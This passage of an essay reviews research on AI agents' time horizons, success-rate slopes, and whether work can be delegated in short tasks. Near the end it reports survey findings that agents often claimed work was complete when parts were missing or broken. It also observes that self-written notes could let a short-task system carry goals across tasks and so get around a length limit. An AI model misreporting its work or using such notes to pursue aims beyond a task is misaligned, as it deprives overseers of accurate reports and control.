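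The November update included some tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person minutes or hours rather than days, so when a model that can complete a week of programming does it worse than people, the failure probably has little to do with long-horizon coherence.

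### Equal multiples, unequal steps

On METR's logarithmic chart, going from three minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to five hours, so readers will naturally take the two jumps as equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether the jumps are equal, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that could rise quickly, slowly or not at all, but could not fall. They used one shape for all 26 systems. In their fuller version, each task has its own difficulty, which they infer from which systems solve it. Human time predicts the average difficulty, and related tasks may all be harder or easier than that average. To test the curves,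 they hid a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. Their curves did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, although for most individual systems the improvement was too small to be certain.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. The curve is close to a straight line outside that range. The tenfold increase in time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. This curve changes the estimates most for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The methods give almost the same estimates for the strongest models, and the paper does not dispute the exponential trend.

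Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each system an ability score that does not refer to human time. After they stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's scale, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to rank systems very well by general ability at software tasks. Converting that ability into hours is less reliable, and the reachable share depends on the hours.

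The curve may not stay straight beyond 30 hours. If it flattened between a week and a month, a modest gain in ability would extend a system's horizon from a week to a month, and the reachable share could jump. If it became steeper, horizons would stall while models continued to improve. Nguyen and Fithian point out that checks built on the straight-line method would not detect either change.

### Delegated work inside AI companies

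AI companies' own researchers run the closest thing to a test on real work, giving agents tasks much like METR's but drawn from ordinary projects. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

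Two months later, a follow-up from OpenAI gave success rates lower than that description might suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

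METR's curve implies a higher success rate. Using the slope from 2025, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should finish about 90% of three-hour tasks, and even one with a 12-hour horizon should finish 77%. OpenAI's researchers may have used weaker models for some of the work, and a task that ends with a human stepping in is not always a failure of the agent. Neither point seems likely to fully explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

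Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that for the same models at 80% success, horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam concluded that the charts were badly misleading about both the level of AI ability and its growth.

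Naam's METR figures are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. Naam also discusses the possible objection that some delegated tasks are impossible, since a researcher can easily ask for an experiment that cannot work. If 19% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at nearly 99% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope from 2025, this alone would shorten its 80% horizon about 32-fold, so the ratio of 33 is weaker evidence than it looks. But the same assumption lowers the expected success rate on three-hour tasks only from 90% to 73%, which is still far above 46%, so the plain success rate supports Naam's case better than his ratios do.

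### A forecast from 2025

The hackathon team also used its task lengths and METR's trend at the time to forecast that AI would be able to do over 60% of remote tasks by 2026, if coherence were the only obstacle. That forecast can now be checked.

The team's prediction about horizons came true early because horizons grew faster than the trend it relied on. In the two illustrative distributions used earlier, 80% of tasks take eight hours or less, and covering 60% of tasks requires a horizon of three to five hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours before 2026 began. A horizon of a working week would cover more than 95% of tasks in either distribution.

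Automation has not kept up with those percentages. There appears to be no count of how many of the team's 6,000 remote tasks agents now perform, so the comparison rests on tests of whole pieces of work. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, half of which take a person less than 11.5 hours. If its horizon is at least 40 hours, METR's curve predicts a success rate of about 70% or more. OpenAI's 46% is even further below what the curve predicts, in a field that closely resembles METR's tasks. Both figures measure what agents can do when given the work. The amount of work employers have actually given them also depends on cost, liability and habit, and could be much smaller.

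Part of the shortfall comes from the definition of reach, since few employers would call a task automated if the agent fails at it half the time. But the 70% estimate already allows for this, so something else must explain the rest of the gap. Either coherence was not the only obstacle, or agents that stay coherent through a week of programming don't stay coherent in other work.

The pattern of failures mostly favours the first explanation. In the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 did no worse on longer projects than on short ones, whereas agents that lost track of long projects should fail mainly at those. In GDPval, by contrast, models' win rates fell as tasks got longer, though those models are more than a year old. Agents also fail at short tasks that require judgment or reading a screen, and a longer horizon in software would not necessarily help with either.

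A cap on task length loses no value on work that an agent would fail anyway. The loss from a cap today would therefore be smaller than the distribution of task lengths suggests, and it will grow if developers remove the other obstacles that make agents fail.

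## How steeply success falls as tasks get longer

An AI system's time horizon is one point on the curve of its success rate against task length, but its reachable share depends on the whole curve. The steepness of the curve, or success–duration slope, therefore matters as much as the point where it crosses 50%. Suppose two systems both have a horizon of eight hours. The first completes nearly all tasks under four hours and almost none over sixteen. The second completes nearly 60% of half-hour tasks and about 40% of month-long ones. A call centre would prefer the first, but an engineering firm might get more from the second if someone can tell its good results from its bad ones.

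### A constant risk of failure

The simplest account of the slope comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. This would happen if tasks were chains of steps like those in Sinha and colleagues' calculation, where one failure ruins the whole. If λ is the risk per unit of time (the hazard rate), the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

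$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/t_{50}}$$

The 50% horizon *t*<sub>50</sub> is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. Setting *S* equal to a required success rate *p* and taking logarithms gives the horizon at that rate:

$$t_p = t_{50} \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

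METR's results fit the constant-risk curve only roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 59-minute 50% horizon, and Ord considered that close enough to the predicted third given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of about one-fifth across models, so the discrepancy is not limited to one model. People depart from the curve even more. Their success rate in METR's data was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that combining people of different ability made the success rate fall more slowly.

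Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk change as the task goes on:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here *s* sets the scale and κ sets the shape. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Because of this result, Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). However, the Weibull curve fitted better than METR's logistic curve for only seven of the language models, and the logistic curve fitted better for another seven.

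These curves are similar near the 50% point but differ greatly elsewhere. The table applies each one to an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 60-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 3% |
| METR's logistic curve, with its average slope | 2.4 hours | 3.6 minutes | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 16% |

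In Ord's comparison, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic curve's, an even wider gap than in the table. He concluded that horizons at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are very uncertain.

An agent's failures on trivial tasks can raise its measured 50% horizon. METR's curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very short tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered Claude Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves also tended to lower the 50% horizon and raise the 80% one, which suggests that METR's published slopes are somewhat too flat.

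### Does the risk change during a task?

A falling hazard would be good news about coherence, because it would mean an agent that gets through the first hours of a task is unlikely to lose its way later. But the same curve can appear when no task has a falling hazard. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks in a test and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate drops by 27% between very short tasks and one-hour tasks, but by only 4% between 16-hour and 17-hour tasks, because almost all the remaining successes are on the easier kind of task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

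Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of METR's or Hamilton's form, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If the hazard is a constant λ, the chance that two runs of a task of length *t* both succeed is *e*<sup>−2λ*t*</sup>, which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. The curve for double successes should then reach any given success rate at half the task length of the single-run curve. The gap between the curves is larger than this if the hazard falls within each task, and smaller if it rises.

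In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose gap was reliably larger. The gap was reliably smaller for the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases. The result was less clear in the newer release and depended on whether task lengths came from timed attempts or estimates. These findings assume that separate runs are independent and that longer tasks are not inherently harder or easier per hour. If the risk does rise, errors may be compounding, which would be a failure of coherence, or long tasks may contain harder problems.

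A more direct method is to lengthen the same task and see when agents fail. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in 10,664 runs. A geometric decline, in which each added step carries the same risk, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance followed a threshold, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length. The task's structure affected how steeply success fell almost as much as the choice of model did. Ord's first model may therefore describe many individual tasks fairly well even if it fits a mixed collection badly. The reachable share depends on the curve for the whole mixture of work rather than for individual tasks, and outside software that curve may be much flatter.

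### A flatter curve for text-based work

The MIT survey of workers by Mertens and colleagues, cited earlier for its task lengths, also measured how often AI models succeed. Workers gave over 60,000 ratings to answers from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The models met that standard 60% of the time. They reached the quality of an average worker 49.7% of the time and exceeded it 27% of the time.

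Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. For each tenfold increase in task length, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) fell by 0.27. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08. In the table, both slopes start at a 60% success rate on 90-minute tasks. The table also includes a slope of −2, which is METR's average drop for individual models (0.6 per doubling) converted to a tenfold increase.

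| Slope per tenfold increase in length | 1.5 hours | 15 hours | 150 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 (MIT survey) | 60% | 53% | 47% |
| −1.08 (METR's data, re-estimated at MIT) | 60% | 34% | 15% |
| −2 (METR's average for single models) | 60% | 17% | 3% |

The two METR slopes probably differ because the MIT figure comes from one curve for many models. Combining weak and strong models flattens the curve, since weak models start failing at shorter task lengths than strong ones. In the MIT survey, curves for single models were not systematically steeper than the combined one. The gap between single-model slopes is therefore closer to sevenfold than fourfold.

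The slope can change the reachable share a lot. The next table compares four systems with the same eight-hour horizon, using the lognormal distribution of task lengths fitted earlier to the MIT survey and assuming every task instance is equally common.

| System with an eight-hour horizon | Share of task instances completed | Share of hours completed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect up to eight hours, useless beyond | 73% | 14% |
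| Slope of −2 | 66% | 23% |
| Slope of −1.08 | 61% | 31% |
| Slope of −0.27 | 53% | 44% |

With a flatter slope, the system completes a smaller share of tasks but a larger share of hours, because it fails more often on tasks shorter than eight hours and succeeds more often on longer ones. Most tasks in the survey are shorter than eight hours, but the longer tasks account for most of the hours. A strict limit on task length would lose far more work in the last case than in the second, because it would rule out many long tasks that the system could have completed. The hours column depends heavily on tasks of several weeks or more, and the survey has few of those.

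The slope also varies by kind of work. It was −0.39 in personal care and service, −0.34 in architecture and engineering, and −0.06 among healthcare practitioners. In about half of the job families it could not be distinguished from zero, though several of those had few ratings. Legal work, for example, had 600 ratings, and its slope could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.5. Comparing tasks only within the same occupation flattened the overall slope to −0.17, so part of the decline occurs because occupations with longer tasks are also harder for the models.

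### Progress on a flat curve

Mertens and colleagues called the steep pattern "crashing waves" and the flat one "rising tides". On a steep curve, a modest improvement takes AI from failing most tasks of a certain length to completing most of them, while on a flat curve it adds a few percentage points at every length. Newer models in the survey outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Larger models had their biggest advantage on short tasks, so their slope was steeper, at −0.32 compared with −0.23 for smaller models.

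Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. Mertens and colleagues extended that trend and projected success rates of 88–97% on most of the survey's tasks by 2030, and 78–91% for work better than an average employee's. They called these figures an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

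The study also found that the length of tasks that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is faster than METR's trend, mostly because the slope is so flat. The models' odds of success improved by about half each year, and with a slope of −1.08 the same improvement would double the task length only every nine or ten months. This is why the researchers preferred to measure progress by success rates.

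A 50% horizon is also much less meaningful on such a curve. With 70% success at an hour and a half and the best models' slope of −0.31, success would not fall to 50% until tasks took about 850 hours, or five months of full-time work. The 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes during the study. The MIT survey would fall well short of the standard for the main analysis in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which excluded benchmarks when most models' slopes were flatter than 0.25 per doubling of task length, or about 0.83 per tenfold increase.

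### Why the slopes differ

Very short tasks account for little of the steepness of METR's curve. METR's suite includes tasks that take people a few seconds, and near-certain success on those might steepen the curve, but when Mertens and colleagues dropped the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99.

Errors in the reported times are a better candidate explanation. If many tasks labelled as ten hours really take two, and vice versa, a steep relationship will look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by starting with METR's slope and adding random errors to the times workers reported. To flatten the slope to −0.27, they needed a typical error of a factor of 5.5, and they considered errors that large implausible.

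Their simulation overstates how large the errors must be to explain the gap, because the reported times already contain errors. If error accounts for part of the spread in the original reports, a typical error of roughly 2.3 times would be enough. But about three quarters of the variation in reported lengths would then be noise, which is hard to believe when the job families come out in such a sensible order. METR found that 80% of its own experts' estimates were within four times the true length. Errors of that size in the survey would be smaller, but they would still make up about half of the variation, so the true slope would be nearer −0.5. Measurement error could therefore explain a meaningful part of the gap, though probably not most of it.

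The form of the tasks seems more important. The prompts were short and self-contained, and the models could write at most 700 words. The week-long task of designing a leadership programme ended with a request to describe the design and how to evaluate it. A person might spend the week consulting managers and checking budgets, but the model only had to write a plausible plan, which takes about as many steps as many of the survey's half-day tasks. The researchers argued that a word limit should hurt long tasks most and so make the curve steeper, and they noted that 84% of the answers were under 600 words. The limit would have that effect if workers had marked down short answers for leaving out the week's work, but they may have judged the answers only as plans.

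Workers also saw only the final answer, and mistakes are harder to spot in some answers than in others. One model overcharged for half a portion of squid on a restaurant bill, which is easy to check. Another claimed that a hotel's weekend rota met the labour budget and rest rules but didn't show the hours, though the worker who rated it did notice that it was confusing and missed steps. A flaw in a nine-month training programme might not appear until the programme was running. If raters miss more errors in longer work, its measured success rate will be too high and the curve too flat. Mertens and colleagues thought that judging only the output would add noise rather than bias, but this kind of noise would vary with task length.

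They gave more weight to differences in the kind of work. METR's software tasks have definite answers, while the survey covers a wider range of work in which many answers may be acceptable. But the survey's computing tasks had a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the average for all work. This suggests that how researchers set and grade the tasks matters more than the occupation they come from.

Format can't be the whole explanation either, because the Remote Labor Index requires complete freelance projects and Claude Fable 5 did no worse on the longer ones. The flat slope may be right for a good deal of work. But the MIT survey is better evidence of how well models write the documents that long tasks produce than of how well they carry out the tasks, so its 47% success rate at 150 hours is not a reliable forecast for agents doing a month's work.

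### Reading the slope as a number of steps

Mertens and colleagues offered an interpretation of the slope that bears directly on coherence. Suppose that a task of length *T* requires *N* critical steps, each depending on the others, and that

$$N = N_0 T^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ is how fast the number of dependent steps grows with length. If γ is 1, a task ten times as long has ten times as many. A model can sustain some number of steps, *B*, before its first fatal mistake, and it succeeds if *B* is at least *N*. If the logarithm of *B* follows a logistic distribution with spread σ, the success rate follows the logistic curve that both research groups use, with slope

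$$\beta = -\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}$$

On this reading, a flat slope means longer tasks contain few extra dependent steps. If σ is the same in both sets of data and γ is 1 for METR's tasks, then γ is 0.25 for the survey's tasks, and a task ten times as long has about 1.8 times as many dependent steps. Most long office work would then need little more coherence than short work.

The data can't establish this interpretation, because they give only the ratio of γ to σ, and a large σ flattens the curve just as a small γ does. Success in the survey might depend mainly on things unrelated to length, such as whether a model knows the relevant regulations or whether a worker likes its style. The slope could then be shallow even if long tasks had many more dependent steps. Mertens and colleagues presented the interpretation as one possibility and did not rely on it for their results. Testing it would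 require counting the dependent steps in a sample of tasks and comparing the counts with the slopes.

### Success in everyday use

For an Economic Index report on usage in November 2025, Anthropic (2026) had Claude judge whether each task in a sample succeeded and estimate how long it would have taken a person. The tasks came from the chat service and from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

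Success through the API fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, crossing 50% at 3.5 hours. If those two groups represent tasks of about half an hour and five hours, the log-odds of success fell by about 0.6 for a tenfold increase in task length, which is between the MIT slope and the re-estimated METR slope. Success in chat declined much more slowly, and Anthropic estimated that it would reach 50% at about 19 hours by extending a fitted line beyond the data. METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the sample, was two hours.

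The first of Anthropic's two reasons for the longer horizons is that users, unlike METR, tend to pick tasks they expect Claude to do well. This raises the success rate at all lengths. It may also flatten the curve, because long tasks take more effort to set up, which gives people more reason to attempt them only when they expect them to work. User selection also makes the figures a poor measure of progress, because people may bring harder work to a better model and the success rate may barely change.

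The second reason applies mainly to chat, where users can correct Claude along the way, whereas the API sample consists of single exchanges. In a long chat, users can divide a task into smaller pieces, reject a bad first draft and point out a forgotten requirement. A modest amount of checking can lengthen the horizon considerably. Suppose a task has ten steps and Claude gets each one right 93% of the time. Without help, it completes the task 48% of the time. If the user catches and repairs half of the mistakes, the rate rises to 70%.

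The 19-hour figure therefore measures Claude and a person working together, with the person supplying some of the coherence. It is a poor guide to what Claude could do alone but quite useful for judging a limit on task length, because a system limited to short tasks would also depend on people to connect its pieces of work. But comparing chat with the API doesn't isolate the effect of this help, because the two services attract different tasks.

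### Effective AI coverage

Anthropic combined these success rates with time shares to estimate how much of each job Claude could do. Its measure, effective AI coverage, is the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully:

$$C = \sum_j \tau_j s_j$$

Here τ<sub>*j*</sub> is the share of the worker's time that task *j* takes, and *s<sub>j</sub>* is Claude's success rate on it. The time shares combine Claude's estimates of task length with O\*NET's survey of how often workers do each task. A task that doesn't appear in the conversations adds nothing. The formula has the same form as the reachable share for one occupation, but uses a separate success rate for each task instead of a curve based on length.

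Data entry workers show why the weighting matters. Claude's users brought it only two of the occupation's nine tasks (22%), but one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of the day, and Claude usually does it well. If that task took 70% of the time and Claude succeeded at it 80% of the time (both invented figures), it alone would bring effective coverage to 56%. Radiologists also rank higher than they would by a count of tasks, because interpreting images and writing reports take up much of their time and Claude has high success rates on both. Microbiologists rank lower because the half of their tasks that Claude covers doesn't include the hands-on laboratory research that takes up most of their hours. Teachers and software developers are also less affected than the number of covered tasks suggests.

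The measure improves on a simple count of tasks, but it can overstate how much long work Claude can do. It applies the success rate from conversations about a task to all the time spent on that task. For example, if O\*NET lists both short memos and long briefs as preparing legal documents, and lawyers use Claude only for the memos, the success rate on memos will also be applied to the hours spent on briefs. Anthropic acknowledged a related problem with teaching, where a conversation that matches the task of giving a lecture may not shorten the lecture.

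## Whether short tasks can be handed over one at a time

The hopeful view of short-task systems rests on a simple argument:

1. Most of the economy's work consists of short tasks.
2. An employer can give each of these tasks to a system that knows nothing about the job beyond the task itself.
3. Therefore a short-task system can do most of the economy's work.

The first premise is roughly true if one counts tasks, but much less true if one counts hours. The second has received less attention because the formula for the reachable share assumes it. Lists of tasks can't be used to test it, because "Reply to a customer" is one line on a list whether the reply requires only the customer's message or three years of dealing with that customer.

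### The five-minute email

Anson Ho of Epoch AI raised the problem when the best agents had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and language models write fluent ones in seconds, yet billions of people still write their own. Ho went through some emails he had received over the previous year and asked why an AI system hadn't handled them.

One of Ho's examples was about a possible job. A model couldn't have answered it because it didn't know whether Ho was interested or when he was free to talk. Another followed up on a conversation about a project, and the model hadn't heard the conversation. Giving advice to people interested in Epoch AI's kind of research required knowing how the organisation works internally. Only one example, a request for feedback on specialised work, needed expertise that Ho thought the models lacked. That obstacle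 has probably shrunk since then, but a more capable model would still lack the information that the other examples required.

Some emails take minutes to write but draw on months of projects, preferences and conversations. Task length measures only the writing time. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem because the human testers also start without knowing the project.

Some of the missing context is easy to supply, and Ho gives access to a calendar as an example. Recording all in-person conversations would be much harder, since it would need new equipment, raise security and privacy problems, and require people to accept being recorded for much of the day. A system would also have to learn how someone likes to write and which opportunities they would consider.

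Ho also described an extreme case. In principle, people can split any work into one-second pieces, so a system that could do every one-second task could automate the whole economy. He called this absurd, because the pieces would depend heavily on context and because of "credit assignment", the problem of working out which piece caused a good or bad result. For example, an engineer designing a bridge might take one second to choose between two bolts. The choice is easy for someone who knows the loads, the delivery dates and what the client has already rejected, but explaining all that takes far longer than choosing. If the bridge later needed expensive repairs, somebody would have to find the mistake among several million one-second decisions.

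The example shows that the second premise fails for small enough pieces, but not how large a piece has to be before it holds. Companies regularly give freelancers a week's work with a page or two of instructions. Whether a piece of work can be handed over depends on how much context it needs relative to its size.

### Projects done eleven minutes at a time

Office workers already do their work in short pieces, which might seem to support the argument. In *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) followed 24 managers, financial analysts and software developers at an outsourcing company. A researcher sat with each person for about three days and timed their activities to the second. The team then grouped the calls, emails and documents that shared a purpose into "working spheres". These ranged from short jobs, such as fixing a fault in a client's software, to projects lasting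 months, such as introducing a quality programme.

People spent an average of 11 minutes in a working sphere before switching to another or being interrupted. Interruptions ended 57% of these stretches. People resumed 77% of the interrupted work the same day, on average after 25 minutes and after working in more than two other spheres. An earlier study by González and Mark found similar stretches of about 12 minutes, made up of activities lasting about three minutes each.

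The same hour can therefore count as short or long work. Suppose an analyst spends 120 hours on a quality programme over three months. That is about 2,400 tasks if each three-minute activity counts as one, about 650 if each 11-minute stretch does, and one if the whole programme does. A system limited to one-hour tasks would appear able to do all of the work under either of the first two counts and none of it under the third. How much it could really do depends on what each stretch of work needs from the earlier ones, not on the unit chosen.

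The people in the study seemed to need quite a lot of context from their earlier work. They found interruptions about their current work helpful, but found those that moved them to a different sphere of work disruptive. One said he forgot what he had been testing and sometimes tested it again. He already knew the project, whereas a system that carried nothing over between tasks would have to learn it from the beginning every time.

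But these workers did finish long projects in short stretches, so long work evidently doesn't require unbroken attention. In *Managing Currents of Work*, González and Mark (2005) observed 36 people at two companies and found that they coped by constantly renewing their overviews of what they were doing. A person could write down at least some of such an overview for an AI system to read. The studies are two decades old and cover only a few workplaces, so the exact number of minutes matters less than the pattern of working in short stretches.

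### When steps are worth handing over together

If every handover takes some human time, an employer may save more by giving an AI system several connected steps together than by giving it each one separately. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice, in which work is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, and the person then checks only the last one.

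If AI succeeds at step *i* with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, and one attempt at the chain takes *t<sub>r</sub>* of the person's time for prompting and checking the final step *r*, the expected human time for a chain from step *ℓ* to step *r* is

$$T = \frac{t_r}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \dots \times q_r}$$

The person repeats the request until the whole chain succeeds. A longer chain fails more often, but each attempt needs only one round of prompting and checking.

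In an invented example, an analyst has to collect figures, analyse them and draft a report, and each step takes 30 minutes by hand. Prompting an AI and checking its work take 20 minutes per attempt, whether it does one step or all three.

| AI's success rate on each step | All by hand | AI does each step separately | AI does all three as a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 minutes | 120 minutes | 160 minutes |
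| 65% | 90 minutes | 92 minutes | 73 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 67 minutes | 27 minutes |

At 65%, none of the steps is worth handing over by itself, because each would take the analyst about 31 minutes instead of 30. Handing over all three together saves 17 minutes.

Each step takes a person half an hour and the whole chain takes an hour and a half, so a system limited to 30-minute tasks could do every step but would not be allowed to do the chain. At a 90% success rate, it would save the analyst 23 minutes, compared with 63 if it could do the whole chain. The reachable share would be the same in both cases, because it counts the work a system can complete, not the time people spend handing it over.

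The model favors chains because it assumes that checking the report takes no longer than checking one step and reveals any earlier mistake. A wrong figure from the first step could easily go unnoticed in a well-written report. If a proper check of the chain doubled the time per attempt to 40 minutes, the chain would take 146 minutes at a 65% success rate, far longer than doing everything by hand. At 90%, it would take 55 minutes and still be the best choice.

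The order of the steps also matters. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, AI always succeeds at half the steps and succeeds 10% of the time at the others. Each step takes five units of time by hand, or one unit to prompt AI and check the result. A job with ten steps takes at least 30 units if easy and hard steps alternate, but 26 if the easy ones come first, because AI can then do those five as one chain that is prompted and checked once. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing, where much of the preparation comes in one block, with tutoring, where similar work is mixed in with the student's questions.

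Their model includes a cost for handing work from one *person* to another. In one example with three tasks, a firm would employ a different worker for each if handoffs were free. But explaining the first task's results takes three times as long as doing the task, so it is cheaper to give the first two to one worker, even though someone with both skills costs more per hour. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, similarly proposes that when tasks are split between workers, the person who receives the work has to reconstruct what came before. If so, the way employers have grouped tasks into jobs is some evidence about the second premise, because employers had a reason to separate tasks long before AI wherever it was cheap to do so.

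Demirer and colleagues tested their model using O\*NET tasks and records of which tasks people bring to Claude. They had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in a plausible working order. In the simplest comparison, a task was 12 percentage points more likely to appear in the Claude data if the task just before or after it also appeared. The difference fell to four or five points when they compared similar tasks in different occupations.

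This supports the model, but fairly weakly. A language model asked to order a list may put similar tasks next to each other, and similar tasks are likely to suit Claude for the same reasons. The data also don't show whether the output of one task went into the next. The runs of neighbouring tasks averaged only 1.45 tasks, so more than half were single tasks.

### Jobs that come apart

Some jobs can be split up. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan the shopping and take the payment. When they only scanned, their scanning productivity rose by over 10%. The handoff is easy because whoever or whatever takes the payment needs to know almost nothing about the scanning except the total.

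*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) calls a job a "weak bundle" if an employer can reassign its tasks separately. In a "strong bundle", AI can improve the work but can't take a task out of the job. The distinction is useful, but it has to be applied job by job, and a task's length doesn't show which kind of job it belongs to.

Programming is harder to split into separate tasks than scanning groceries. The economist Philip Trammell argues in *Workflows and Automation* that doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes his example of a programmer who lets a language model write the code and then debugs it. Even if the model writes the code perfectly well, the programmer misses the understanding that comes from writing it, so debugging can take longer. If writing and debugging used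 to take four hours each and debugging now takes twice as long, it fills all eight hours and the model has saved no time.

### Notes, instructions and supervision

People can at least partly make up for what the system lacks by writing instructions, keeping notes between tasks, and correcting mistakes as they appear. As tasks got longer in Anthropic's data, Claude's success rate fell more slowly in chat, where users can steer it, than through the API, although users also chose different tasks for the two.

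*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes one case in which an agent failed at a data analysis because it couldn't find its way through the folders. After a person collected the files, the agent finished the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

The same study recorded 48 professionals doing 16 kinds of computer work with whatever tools they liked. Those who gave AI a single step worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. This favours the second premise, as long as a person remains in charge of the whole task. But only about a quarter of the recordings involved AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps, so the slowdown seems to be based on about three recordings. The people who gave AI the whole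 task also tended to have less expertise.

More context isn't always better, either. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described agents drifting off course as a session went on, and one blamed the amount of context that builds up over 30 minutes or an hour. They rarely watched the agents at work and mostly reviewed the results afterwards. Starting a new session with a short summary may avoid the drift, but somebody has to decide what to include.

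Who writes the notes also matters for safety. If a short-task system writes its own notes and reads them at the start of each task, the notes could carry aims from one task to the next, and a series of short tasks could serve a long-term goal. Having a person write or carefully check the notes would preserve more of the purpose of restricting the system to short tasks, but it takes that person's time.

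### The cost of explaining and checking

Most of the evidence on how much time this takes comes from software development. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied five weeks of coding-agent use by 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In a typical request, the agent received about 400 times as much text as it returned, because the software resends the earlier context on every turn. Agarwal and colleagues consider the engineers' time the larger cost, but the company's records don't include it.

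Checking agents' work seems to be hard even when agents save effort overall. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. About 41% often saw agents report that work was complete when parts were missing or broken, and 65% noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. Code might deteriorate this way if agents completed each task acceptably without keeping the whole project in order, but it might also do so as a project grows without AI.

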